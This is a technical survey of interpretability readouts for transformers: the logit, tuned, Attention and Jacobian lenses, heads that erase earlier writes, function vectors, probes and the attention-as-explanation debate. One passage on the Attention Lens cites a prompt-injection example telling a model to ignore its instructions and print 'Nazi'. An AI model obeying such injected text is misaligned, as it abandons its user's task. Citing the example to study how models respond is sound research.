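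When tested on random tokens repeated three times, where statistics about which words go together are useless, the induction heads still attended to the token after the earlier copy, as the account predicts. A software bug had distorted the diagram of which heads feed into which, and a later correction changes one detail of the account. The corrected diagram keeps the link from the previous-token head but shows that two of the induction heads also depend on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

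A write of this kind can still change the lens's output through normalization. For example, a stream might have four numbers, with the unembedding reading only the first three and a later head's keys reading the fourth. The state (2, 1, 0, 0) has a root mean square of 1.118, and dividing by it gives the first two tokens scores of 1.789 and 0.894. If a head then writes (0, 0, 0, 5), the root mean square rises to 2.739 and the scores fall to 0.730 and 0.365. The first token goes from 2.4 times as probable as the second to 1.4 times as probable. An analyst might conclude that the head made the prediction less certain, although it only stored information for a later head to read.

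Ferrando and colleagues describe logit spectroscopy, a 2024 extension of the lens that can help find such writes. It uses a singular value decomposition of W_U to sort the stream's directions by how strongly the unembedding responds to them, then splits them into bands. Analysts can then project a state or a write onto each band. If most of a write with a large norm lies in the weakest bands, it will barely affect the lens's output, and a later layer probably uses it.

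### Heads that erase earlier writes

Even when the unembedding reads a component's output well, a later component can cancel that output. Elhage and colleagues reported hints of this in neurons whose output weights point nearly opposite to their input weights, and in heads that attend mostly to their own position and have large negative eigenvalues. They suspected that these components free up space in the stream.

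Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a model with 4 layers, 512 dimensions and separate embedding and unembedding matrices. They measured how much of a write b remains in a later state a with the projection ratio

PR(a, b) = (a · b) / ‖b‖²

If a head writes (2, 0, 0) and the state is later (2, 1, 0), the ratio is 1. If another head then writes (−1.8, 0, 0), the ratio falls to 0.1. When the ratio is computed for a single component's output, it is negative if that output has a negative dot product with b.

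They computed this ratio for every head and MLP on 300 random samples of the training data. For the output of L0H2 (layer 0, head 2, counting from zero), the ratio stayed at about 1 until the end of layer 1, then fell to a median of 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2's output and together removed a median of 90.7% of it. The middle half of the cases ranged from 70% to 113%, so in some cases the six heads removed more than L0H2 had written.

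The heads might have written in that direction regardless of L0H2's output. To rule this out, Janiak and colleagues subtracted that output from the input to the six heads' value vectors and left everything else unchanged. The ratio after layer 2 was then 0.91 instead of 0.12, so the heads were mostly responding to L0H2's output by adding its negative.

Erasure can make direct logit attribution misleading. At every position in 30 samples, Janiak and colleagues measured L0H2's contribution to the logit difference between the model's top two tokens, and compared it with the part of the six later heads' contributions that depended on L0H2. The correlation was −0.702 and the fitted line had a slope of −0.613, so on average the later heads cancelled about 61% of what L0H2 appeared to add.

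To show how far this can mislead, they found tokens whose unembedding rows line up with L0H2's output and wrote four prompts where the model predicts those tokens. One describes something in a cupboard, "either on the top or on the", and the model favors "bottom" over "top" by a logit difference of 1.07. Attribution gives L0H2 a clear share of the credit. But when the researchers replaced L0H2's input with unrelated text, its attributed contribution stayed about the same on all four prompts, so the head can't be using the cupboard description to favor "bottom". Four other heads with high attribution scores lost most of their attributed contribution in the same test.

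The attribution arithmetic is still correct. L0H2's write does favor "bottom", and the later heads' writes do lower it. The mistake is interpreting one term of the sum without the term that cancels it. A lens applied between layers 0 and 2 has the same problem, because it reads L0H2's write before the later heads cancel it. Tokens could score high there and drop after layer 2, and an analyst might mistake them for candidate predictions that later layers ruled out. Copy suppression can look similar in a plot, but there a head lowers the logit of a token that the model was actually about to predict.

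Janiak and colleagues studied one head in one small model and deliberately chose misleading prompts, so their results show that the error can happen but not how common it is. They recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers, so that a constant push toward one token cancels out, and checking the attribution with activation patching.

### A correct answer that the last layers override

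The reading can also shift away from a correct answer in late layers. Datta and colleagues asked models from the LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma families to count letters, with prompts such as "The number of p's in apple is". The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often. Most models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma mostly answered "1", while LLaMA spread its answers almost evenly.

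The information was still in the models. A linear classifier, trained separately for each layer, could predict the count from the state at the word's last token with over 80% accuracy in most layers. The test words were not in the classifier's training data, and the classifier worked even when the model's own answer was wrong. At the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer, accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B was lower and stayed below 80%.

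For the lens analysis, they took about 100 prompts that a model had answered incorrectly and tracked

P(the model's answer) − P(the correct answer)

through the layers. The gap widened sharply at the end. In Qwen2.5-3B, the second-to-last MLP accounted for about 4 percentage points, the last attention layer for 9 and the last MLP for 8. In LLaMA 3.2 3B, nearly all of it came from the last MLP, at about 7.5 points. Larger models and instruction-tuned versions showed much the same pattern.

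Datta and colleagues conclude that late components suppress the correct answer. The gap alone can't establish this. They selected prompts that the model answered incorrectly, so the gap has to be positive at the end, and it will be near zero in early layers if no number is probable yet. The gap can also widen without suppression. If the probability of the correct count stays at 0.2 while that of a wrong count rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the gap grows by 0.3. Activation patching gives some independent support for their conclusion. In Qwen2.5-3B, copying the activation of one final-layer head from a clean run into a run with an altered prompt consistently moved the model further from the correct answer.

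The trained classifier, not the lens, also found the correct count in earlier layers. An analyst using only the lens would have seen the wrong answer gain probability near the end, with little sign that the state at the word held the correct count.

### Patterns that change from model to model

The 2020 plots suggest a gradual approach to the answer, but this pattern may not hold elsewhere. Da Silva and colleagues tested DoLa, a method published in 2024 that depends on it. DoLa assumes that factual knowledge emerges gradually in the later layers, so it compares the final prediction with the lens reading of an earlier layer and favors tokens whose probability has risen in between.

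They ran it on ten models from seven families. On the single-answer version of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, accuracy rose from 0.26 to 0.32 in the original Llama 7B. It didn't change in Llama 3 8B and fell from 0.44 to 0.39 in Qwen 2 72B.

The lens readings suggest why. The probabilities of correct and incorrect answers both stayed low through the early layers and began to rise at the same layer, so comparing with an earlier layer could do little to tell them apart. The curves also differed between models, so the layer at which answers become readable in one model does not predict that layer in another. An answer's absence at the halfway point may be normal in one model and unusual in another.

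Some of these differences may come from the readout. Ferrando and colleagues note that the lens fails to produce plausible predictions in some models, which led researchers to train corrected lenses. If a middle layer is unreadable, the model may not have formed a prediction yet, or W_U may be the wrong matrix for reading that layer.

### When the lens and the attention pattern disagree

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to check |
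|---|---|---|
| The attended token ranks low before and after the attention layer | The head transforms what it reads, or other writes outweigh it | The head's write and its contribution to that token's logit |
| The attended token is the start token and leaves no trace in the reading | Attention sink with a short value vector | The length of the weighted vector from that position |
| The attended token's lead over other tokens shrinks when the head runs | Copy suppression, or another head in the layer | The head's OV table, then each head's contribution |
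| The head writes a long vector but the ranking hardly moves | The write serves a later head's queries, keys or values | Ablate the head and compare later attention weights |
| All leads shrink together and the order stays the same | A large write elsewhere increased the normalization divisor | Repeat both readings with the same divisor |
| The first state reads as the input token and the next one doesn't | The model ties its embedding and unembedding | Compare the two matrices |
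| A token rises early and fades later, whatever the prompt | A later head erases an earlier write | The projection ratio, then unrelated text as the earlier head's input |
| The correct answer leads until the last layers and then loses | Late suppression, or late support for a rival | Plot the two probabilities separately |
| Early and middle layers read as nonsense | No prediction yet, or coordinates that W_U doesn't fit | A corrected lens |
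| Two programs name different top tokens for the same layer | Different states or different normalization | Whether each reads before or after attention, and which scale and offset it applies |

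## Using a trained or corrected readout instead

When the logit lens produces nonsense from a model's middle layers, the information may still be there, in directions that W_U doesn't read. Corrected lenses address this by adding a map between the state and the vocabulary. The method of obtaining this map differs between lenses, so the tokens they produce mean different things.

A residual stream of two numbers can show the problem. Let the unembedding rows be (1, 0) for "Paris" and (0, 1) for "the", ignoring normalization. Suppose the middle layers represent "Paris" as (0, 1), and a later layer swaps the two entries. The model ends at (1, 0) and answers "Paris", but the logit lens gives "the" in the middle layers. Swapping the entries before unembedding changes the reading to "Paris". In a real model, nobody knows the right correction matrix in advance, and each layer may need a different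 one.

Belrose and colleagues found signs of such drift. According to the summary of their results in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), the covariance of the states (which entries vary together, and how much) differs more between layers that are farther apart. The logit lens was also biased toward some tokens, unreliable in early layers, and failed entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

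### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' remedy, the tuned lens, gives each layer an affine map, which is a matrix A_ℓ plus a constant vector b_ℓ:

tuned_ℓ(x) = softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ x + b_ℓ))

*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) describes training that starts with A_ℓ as the identity, so the tuned lens begins as the logit lens. Training then adjusts the map to minimize KL(final ‖ lens), the divergence between the model's final prediction and the lens's reading. The top token is therefore the best guess, from this state, at the model's final prediction. Unlike the logit lens, the tuned lens accounts for what later layers usually add.

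A lens can lower this divergence without reading the state at all. Suppose it used only b_ℓ and gave the same distribution q at every position. The average divergence would be

constant − Σ_t p̄_t ln q_t

where p̄ is the average of the model's final predictions. This is smallest when q = p̄, so the best such lens always favors the tokens the model predicts most often, such as "the" and the comma. Gurnee and colleagues found something close to this in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic. There the matrix A_ℓ was effectively the identity, and removing b_ℓ made the tuned lens read almost exactly like the logit lens. Its advantage in predicting the output came from the constant.

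A corrected readout can reveal content in the middle layers that W_U alone misses. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) built a model from units designed to be easy to interpret, but what those units wrote to the residual stream in the middle layers was still unreadable through W_U. A tuned lens made the computation behind a completion visible several layers earlier. However, *Surrogate Fidelity* replaced the logit lens with a tuned lens in a small test on yes/no questions and found no sign that the change mattered much to its results.

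### A separate map for each head

Sakarvadia, Khan and colleagues (*Attention Lens*, 2023) applied the same idea to single heads. For each head, they trained a matrix that replaces W_U and maps the head's write directly to one score per vocabulary token. They fitted it by minimizing the KL divergence between these scores and the model's output.

GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, and each head's lens is a matrix with about 38 million entries. The full set has about 5.5 billion parameters, more than 30 times as many as the model. Training the 12 lenses for one layer took about 1,200 GPU hours.

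In one example, the prompt is an instruction to correct the grammar of a sentence, and the lens for L9H8 gives mostly punctuation and common words. When the prompt also includes an instruction to ignore the model's instructions and print "Nazi", the lens gives "German", "Holocaust", "Naz" and "Reich" near the top, with "Nazi" itself in sixth place. The added text clearly changed the head's output, but the example doesn't include attention weights, so it can't show which token the head attended to.

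Sakarvadia and colleagues train their lenses to predict the next token from a single head's output. Such a lens can learn to predict any word that tends to follow when the head writes a certain vector, whether or not the head contributed to that word. *Counting Circuits* used this kind of lens and found answers in hundreds of heads, which illustrates the risk of crediting heads that did not contribute. Sakarvadia and colleagues suggest instead fitting lenses for attention to the relation between a head's output and the model's input, because heads may mainly retrieve information, but they had not yet tried this. They trained lenses only for GPT-2 Small and left quantitative evaluation to future work.

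### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026. It measures how changing a state would change what the model goes on to produce. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here, each entry gives the change in one number of a final state per unit of change in one number of an intermediate state. The lens averages these tables:

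J_ℓ = average of ∂x_t'^L / ∂x_t^ℓ over prompts, positions t, and positions t' ≥ t

lens(x) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ x))

The average is over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, sampled from text resembling the model's training data. Computing it takes one backward pass per dimension of the final state for each prompt, and the resulting matrix can be reused for any text. Because t' can be later than t, the top token is one that the state, on average across contexts, makes the model more likely to produce now or later.

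Setting J_ℓ to the identity gives the logit lens, and the two agree at the last layer. There, a final state depends only on itself, so the Jacobian is the identity when t' = t and zero otherwise. A 128-token prompt has 8,256 pairs with t' ≥ t, and t' = t in 128 of them, which makes the average 0.0155 times the identity. Normalization removes that factor. (In practice, the version Gurnee and colleagues used on Sonnet 4.5 stops at the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes added noise.)

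The Jacobian lens and the tuned lens both use one linear map per layer, but correlations affect them differently. Suppose one entry a of a middle-layer state is +1 or −1, equally often. A later head copies a number z, also +1 or −1, from another position to the output, and z equals a in 90% of texts. The best linear prediction of z from a is 0.8a, because the average of az is 0.9 − 0.1. The tuned lens is fitted to the output, so it would use a to predict z. But changing a doesn't change z, so the corresponding entry in the Jacobian lens is zero.

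*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, argues that a fitted map also picks up what the model will probably compute later, whereas an infinitesimal change causes little further processing in later layers. The review also reports that versions of the Jacobian lens that count only the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens in the Global Workspace paper's tests, so most of the measured improvement over the logit lens comes from including later tokens.

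Averaging the Jacobian discards how it varies with the prompt and the position. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* tries to recover some of this variation by sorting each layer's states into eight clusters, averaging the Jacobian within each cluster, and combining the eight matrices.

We can also apply the matrix J_ℓ to a single write. If ũ_t is row t of W_U J_ℓ, then ũ_t · (A_ij W_O v_j) measures how much source j's part of a head's write favors token t, accounting for the average effect of later layers. This is the earlier logit contribution with ũ_t in place of u_t, and it splits by source in the same way. J_ℓ must be the matrix for the point in the model where the head writes.

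### Hidden steps and next tokens

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts where the model has to work out a concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They counted how often each lens placed that concept among its top k tokens at any layer, for a range of k. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two sets and substantial on the other four, which included multilingual prompts and arithmetic. The tuned lens came last, and on two sets it recovered almost none of the concepts.

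One prompt has the answer "red", with Mars as an intermediate step. The Jacobian lens gives "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increases. The logit lens also gives "Mars" and "red" in upper layers, but gives fragments such as "vah" below layer 58, on a scale where the last layer is 100. The tuned lens gives "red" from layer 38 onward without giving "Mars" first, because it is trained to match the model's final output.

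On prompts that take several steps of reasoning, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for a hidden concept changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the logit lens's or the tuned lens's direction. This is evidence that the Jacobian lens's directions are closer to the ones the model uses. However, the tuned lens predicted the next token best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens did worse than even the logit lens through most of the network.

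In roughly the first third of the model, the Jacobian lens's readings were noisy and largely uninterpretable. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether early states lack the kind of content the lens reads or whether the average Jacobian fails to read it over so many layers. They also found a change at about the same depth without using the lens. When they replaced a country's embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings, the state followed the proportions of the mixture in early layers, but from about layer 38 it settled near one country or the other. This makes the boundary more credible, though early layers could still hold content that the lens misses.

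The paper describes the words its lens finds in the middle layers as "neither pure echoes of the input nor predictions of the next token". After the single word "shark" in a list, for instance, the lens found "whale", "swimming" and "submarine", among other words. Both parts of this generalization have exceptions. In the final few layers the lens does give the next token, and in the mixture experiment the country at the position being read often appeared among its top 25 tokens.

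### Replications on open models

The main results used Anthropic's own models, which outsiders can't inspect. Evidence from open models is accumulating, and the results vary with the size of the model and what the lens is used to find.

In an informal test on GPT-2 Small and Medium in September 2026, using 60 prompts, the Jacobian lens ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in the small model and 22 of 23 in the medium one. When the tester kept only the largest 1% of the entries in J_ℓ, the Jacobian lens appeared to do better than the logit lens at seven of the 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts, only nine different tokens ranked first, all of them generic filler such as commas. A lens that always favors common tokens scores well on next-token ranks, and b_ℓ helps a tuned lens in the same way.

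Gurnee and colleagues also reported that the Jacobian lens loses at next-token prediction, and this test didn't look for hidden intermediate concepts, so most of these results are not a failed replication of their main claim. It is harder to explain why the lens also did worse at predicting the next few tokens after that, which it should be suited to. The tester fitted it on at most 150 sequences, but Gurnee and colleagues found that ten prompts were enough for it to beat the other lenses on their own tests. The lens may work less well in small models.

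Results from other models fit that explanation. *JLence*, an informal reimplementation, measured how often each lens's top token matched the model's own. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the logit lens did as well as the Jacobian lens or better. At layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B, the Jacobian lens matched in 10.7% of cases and the logit lens in 2.7%. When Gemma-2-9b was asked about the capital of the Eiffel Tower's country, the Jacobian lens ranked "Paris" first from layer 25, with "France" close behind, while the logit lens didn't rank "Paris" first until layer 31. These are also next-token results, and they are better than those Gurnee and colleagues report for Sonnet 4.5.

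*J-Space* (2026) gives a single-prompt example of a hidden concept in Gemma-3-4b, which has 34 layers. After "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the Jacobian lens shows "spiders" from layer 21, while the logit lens shows "spider" only after layer 26. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, the largest of these open models.

One finding from Sonnet 4.5 didn't hold in the smaller models tested in *JLence*, which have up to nine billion parameters. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the lens's direction for Spanish with the one for French changed which author the model named as writing in a passage's language, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish. In the smaller models, the continuation switched to French as well. The directions affect what the smaller models do, but they seem less specific than in Sonnet 4.5.

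The choice of target also affects whether a lens works. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) studied models that run the same layers several times. A lens targeting the final state failed as a readout, but changing only the target made it usable. In *Welcome to the J-Space*, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced ready-made lenses for 12 standard models, including some from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, so a first look no longer requires computing Jacobians.

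### Vectors that steer a task but don't decode

Some vectors strongly affect a model's answers but decode to noise. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) studied function vectors, which make a model perform a task when added to its residual stream. Nadaf computed each vector by averaging the last position's state over 15 prompts with worked examples of the task and subtracting the average over 15 prompts without them. He tested 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital, on six models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families.

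A task counted as steerable if adding the vector gave an accuracy above 0.10, and as decodable if the logit lens put the answer among its top ten tokens in more than 10% of cases at its best layer. Of the 72 combinations of task and model, 58 were both steerable and decodable, 10 were only steerable, 3 were only decodable and 1 was neither. On the capitals task in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, steering at layer 4 reached an accuracy of 0.880 (0.665 on average over prompt wordings). The lens's best result was 0.056, at layer 32.

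Nadaf concludes that the vectors act through directions the unembedding can't read, but these ten cases are weaker evidence for that than they look. He applied the lens to states without the vector added, and layer 32 is that model's last, where the lens gives the model's own output. A score of 0.056 there mainly shows that the model doesn't begin with the expected token without steering. The two scores also use different criteria. Steering succeeds if the answer appears anywhere in the first few generated tokens, while the lens succeeds only if it gives the answer's first token at one position. A model that starts with "the city of" could pass the first test and fail the second. On the first-letter task, repeating the whole word might also pass the steering test.

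To test whether the coordinates caused the gaps, Nadaf trained a version of the tuned lens, and 13 of 14 remained. (The 14 are steerable-only cases, four more than in the main count.) The exception, first letters in Llama's instruction-tuned version, rose from 0.047 to 0.128. But his lens only rescales each entry of the state and adds a constant, and he fitted it to the final state by squared error. In the two-number example, rescaling turns (0, 1) into (0, b), so the state still contributes zero to the score for "Paris". The test therefore can't rule out the kind of drift a full tuned lens is meant to repair. A nonlinear classifier recovered the answer in five of the ten main cases.

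His reading of the vectors themselves is more convincing. Even for tasks with steering accuracy above 0.90, the top 50 tokens were fragments such as "deo" and "aber", and on average at most 3.5% of them were correct answers to any question in the task. This makes sense because the same vector has to produce "Paris" for France and "Rome" for Italy, so it can't contain either answer and instead changes what later layers do with the country already in the prompt.

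Adding a vector like this can still make later states readable. In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, adding the object-color vector raised the lens's score from 0.012 to 0.918. In Llama and Gemma, steering barely changed the lens's readings on the steerable-only tasks. An attention head whose output works like a function vector could therefore be essential to an answer and still look like noise when decoded on its own.

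### Why a better lens may not name the attended token

| Readout | Map from the state or write | Fitted to | The attended token comes first if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | None before W_U | Nothing | W_U already gives it the highest score |
| Tuned lens | A_ℓ x + b_ℓ, then W_U | The model's final prediction | It looks like the model's next token |
| Attention Lens | One matrix per head, in place of W_U | The model's final prediction | The head's write tends to go with it as the next token |
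| Jacobian lens | J_ℓ x, then W_U | Nothing; an average of derivatives | The state most favors producing it now or later |

None of these readouts is fitted to name the attended token, so improving one may not bring it closer to the attention pattern. For example, in "The capital of France is", a head at "is" may attend to "France", but a perfect tuned lens would output "Paris" at that position at every layer. Improving the lens would therefore make it output "France" less often.

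The Jacobian lens may be more likely to show "France", since a model might keep the country available for later use. But the comparison in which it beat the other lenses used only concepts absent from the prompt. An attended token is always in the prompt, so the comparison doesn't measure how often the lens would show one.

Writes that serve another head's keys also remain hard to read. The Jacobian includes a state's effect on later attention weights, so such a write can influence the reading. In the "plasma" example, the previous-token head's write leads a later head to copy "plasma", but in another text the later head would copy a different word. The average effect over a thousand prompts therefore points to no particular token, and there is no reason for it to point to "say", the token the previous-token head attended to.

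## Finding out which token was attended to, and whether it can be recovered

An analyst who can run the model can find the attended token from the attention weights, which the model computes on every run, without a vocabulary readout. Recovering the token from stored states is harder, and how much an analyst can learn depends on which states they have and whether they also have the model.

### Reading the weights and changing the source

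Most software for open models can return the attention weights as one table per head, with a row for each destination and a column for each source. The fastest attention code never stores this table, so getting it may require a slower version. Averages over heads are much less informative than these tables, since one head that attends sharply to a word has little effect on an average that includes hundreds that don't.

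*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) used such averages to study why models sometimes say a word after being told not to. On the prompts where most failures occurred, the average weight on the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model said it anyway and 0.012 when it didn't. The average weight on "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. The paper calls attention weights a routing signal and cautions that they don't directly indicate what information the model uses. The averages could also hide a difference in a few heads.

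To learn whether a source mattered, one has to change something and run the model again. Suppose a head at the end of "The capital of France, as everyone knows, is" gives "France" a weight of 0.7. There are three natural changes:

1. Replace "France" with "Italy" in the prompt. This changes the state at that position in every layer, and every later position that reads from it.
2. Subtract the weighted vector A_ij W_O v_j for "France" from the head's write. This removes only what this head took from this position.
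3. Set the head's score for "France" to minus infinity before the softmax. As when one removes a sink from the softmax, the head's other weights grow, here by a factor of about 3.3, so any effect may come from those instead.

If replacing the token changes "Paris" to "Rome" but subtracting the vector changes nothing, the prediction depends on the country but doesn't need this head's contribution. Another head may read "France" directly, or an earlier layer may have copied information about the country to the comma's position. A backup head may also take over, as in GPT-2 Small's circuit for names.

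Attention weights are a better guide to which sources to test first when each is combined with its gradient (how fast the output changes as the weight changes). Serrano and Smith removed tokens from a classifier's attention in order of importance and checked how soon its decision changed. According to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), the combined ranking predicted importance better than the weights alone.

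### Whether attention weights explain a prediction

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argued that attention weights largely fail to explain predictions. The debate that followed was about LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. In these models, a single attention layer averages the states, and the classifier predicts from that average.

Their first test compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, one based on gradients and one on leaving the word out. The correlations were often weak. In the second test, they changed only the attention weights of a trained model. They first shuffled the weights at random, then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost the same. They found such weights easily. They argued that if very different weights lead to the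 same prediction, the original ones can't be a faithful account of why the model made it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first test but disputed the second. A model computes its weights with parameters that it learned together with everything else, and Jain and Wallace had cut that connection. They had also searched separately for each text. A film review in one of their datasets has 179 words on average and the output is one number, so it is no surprise that many sets of weights produce the same output. To be a real alternative, the weights should come from a single model that produces them for every text. (Bhardwaj and colleagues later made a similar objection to the proof that different weights can give the same write.)

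Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks needed attention. They trained models with equal weights on every word and compared F1 scores, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1. For news articles about world affairs or business, the score was 0.960 with equal weights and 0.964 with learned ones. They dropped the two news datasets, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". For predicting diabetes from hospital notes, equal weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706.

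Next they trained the same model with eight random seeds to see how much the attention weights vary when only the seed changes. For patients without diabetes, the weights differed a lot between seeds, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found look less remarkable. For short film-review sentences (SST), the weights hardly differed.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained an adversary, a complete model rewarded for matching the original's predictions while using different attention weights. It often succeeded. On long film reviews (IMDb), one adversary had an F1 score of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original, although its attention weights differed from the original's by more than half the maximum possible amount on average. This confirmed that alternative weights exist, though they were less extreme than those from the separate searches.

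In their last test, they gave different sets of weights to a simpler classifier that sees each word without its context:

| Weights given to the simpler classifier | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

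The LSTM's weights worked better than the ones the simpler classifier learned by itself, and the adversary's weights were much worse on three of the four tasks. This is good evidence that trained attention picks out informative words. But a word can be informative without being the reason for the LSTM's decision, so the test doesn't establish that the weights are faithful.

Much of the disagreement is about the word "explanation". Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which a person finds convincing, from a faithful one, which describes what the model did. They conclude that anyone looking to attention for a single faithful explanation should be cautious. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) cites later work arguing that whether attention explains a model's output depends heavily on the task, which fits the news results.

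The attention weights of a transformer head show exactly how it mixed its value vectors. The dispute is about how that mixture affects the model's prediction. More computation lies between the two in a transformer, where hundreds of heads and many MLPs contribute, than in an LSTM with one attention layer.

### What the attended position still holds

Attention weights refer to positions, and Brunner and colleagues measured in BERT how much a position's state still depends on its own token. They computed how sensitive each state is to small changes in each input token's vector, and turned the sensitivities into shares:

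c_ij = ‖∂x_j^ℓ / ∂x_i^0‖ / Σ_k ‖∂x_j^ℓ / ∂x_k^0‖

This is the share of input token i in the state at position j after layer ℓ. A position's own token had a median share of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth and last. Even 10.7% is well above an equal share, which would be under 2% for the average sequence of 58 tokens. In the first three layers, a position's own token always had the largest share. In the last two, some other token had a larger share at 30% of positions. Most of the context came from nearby words.

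The shares measure sensitivity, though, and a state can respond weakly to a token and still identify it. So Brunner and colleagues also tried to recover the tokens. For each layer, they trained a linear map from a state back to the input vector at the same position, then picked the input vector in the same sentence that was nearest to the map's output. This found the right token for 93% of the states in the last layer. Without the trained map, states stayed close to their own input vectors only up to about layer 4, and the success rate then fell steadily.

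Picking a token from the same sentence is much easier than picking one from the whole vocabulary. BERT's input vectors also include the position, so a map that recovered only the position would still choose the correct token. Brunner and colleagues cite evidence that BERT discards much of its position information after layer 3, so position recovery is less likely to explain the results for deep layers.

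A position can therefore still be recognizable as "France" when its state depends mostly on other words. This makes it risky to add up a position's attention weights across layers, because the position holds a different mixture in each layer.

The way a state stores its token also changes with depth. A map trained on layer 1 recovered fewer than 70% of tokens when applied to layers 11 and 12. The map trained on layer 12 was more accurate on earlier layers than on layer 12.

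### Models whose deep layers read only the token

In a standard model, every value vector after the first layer can depend on context. In *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether deep layers need that context. They trained 12-layer models with 135 million parameters in which the last four layers computed value vectors from each token's initial embedding. Queries and keys still came from the residual stream.

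The loss on new text fell slightly, from 0.854 to 0.845 bits per byte, and adding the usual value vectors back gave no further improvement. But when all 12 layers, including the early ones, used the first layer's value vectors, the loss rose to 0.872.

Their final design, Bank of Values, replaces the computation with a learned table that stores one value vector per vocabulary token for each layer in the last third of the model. At 780 million parameters and 100 billion training tokens, it beat standard attention on 16 of 21 benchmarks. The evidence that dropping context helps is weaker at this size. In a comparison with less training, a version that computed values from embeddings without the table averaged 0.259 on the benchmarks, against 0.260 for standard attention and 0.272 for Bank of Values. Some of the gain probably comes from the table's extra parameters, or from its lower compute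 use, which He and colleagues suggest let the model train on more text with the same total compute.

In the modified layers, the value vector at each position depends only on the token there. "France" has the same value vector in every sentence, so an OV table built from the stored vectors would describe exactly what a head takes from each position. Geva and colleagues' results on factual queries show that this doesn't hold for models with standard attention.

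### Probes on stored states

Suppose someone has a saved state from the last position of a prompt and wants to know which token a certain head attended to. They could train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from a state. Training needs examples with known answers:

1. Run the same model on many texts and save the state at a destination after the head has written to it.
2. Label each state with the token the head attended to.
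3. Fit the classifier on some of the texts and measure its accuracy on the others.
4. Apply it to the saved state.

The trained maps for BERT are probes of this kind, with the token at the state's own position as the label.

High probe accuracy shows that the state predicts the attended token, but not that the head put this information there. In "The capital of France is", other heads may have written information about the country to the same position. One check is to train a second probe on the state from just before the head's layer. If the second probe is equally accurate, the information was already there. Accuracy can also be high because the head usually attends to the same token. If it attends to the start token in 90% of texts, a probe that always outputs "start token" is right 90% of the time without using the state.

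A successful probe also doesn't prove that the model uses the information the probe found. Datta and colleagues' classifiers recovered the number of letters in a word even when the model then gave the wrong number. To test whether the model uses the information, one would have to intervene, such as by removing the direction the probe relies on and checking whether the output changes. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent, since it may be in a form that a linear classifier can't pick up.

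### Why different prompts end in different states

A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that decoder-only transformers are almost surely injective, where the input is the whole prompt and the output is the final state at its last position.

This is surprising because many of a transformer's parts are not injective. RMSNorm, for instance, maps (1, 2) and (2, 4) to the same vector, apart from the effect of a tiny constant added to avoid dividing by zero. But the theorem concerns only the states that prompts can produce. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, and the space of possible states is continuous, so there is plenty of room for each prompt to produce a different state.

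The proof can be illustrated with a model that has a single parameter θ. If two prompts lead to the states θ² and 2θ, the states are equal only when θ is 0 or 2. A number drawn at random from a bell curve has probability zero of being exactly 0 or 2. The proof extends this idea to a full model:

1. The final state is a real-analytic function of the parameters, meaning a very smooth function that a power series can describe near every point. The same holds for the squared distance between the final states of two prompts.
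2. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw avoids with probability one.
3. It isn't zero everywhere, because some parameters separate the two prompts. If they differ in the last token, switch off the layers so that the state is just the embedding and position. If they first differ earlier, set one head to attend from the last position to that place and copy its token.
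4. Random initialization therefore avoids a collision (two prompts with the same state) with probability one. The number of pairs is finite, so this holds for all of them together.
5. A step of gradient descent can stretch and bend the space of parameters, but it can't squash a region with positive volume into a set of measure zero. After any finite number of steps, the probability of a collision is still zero. ∎

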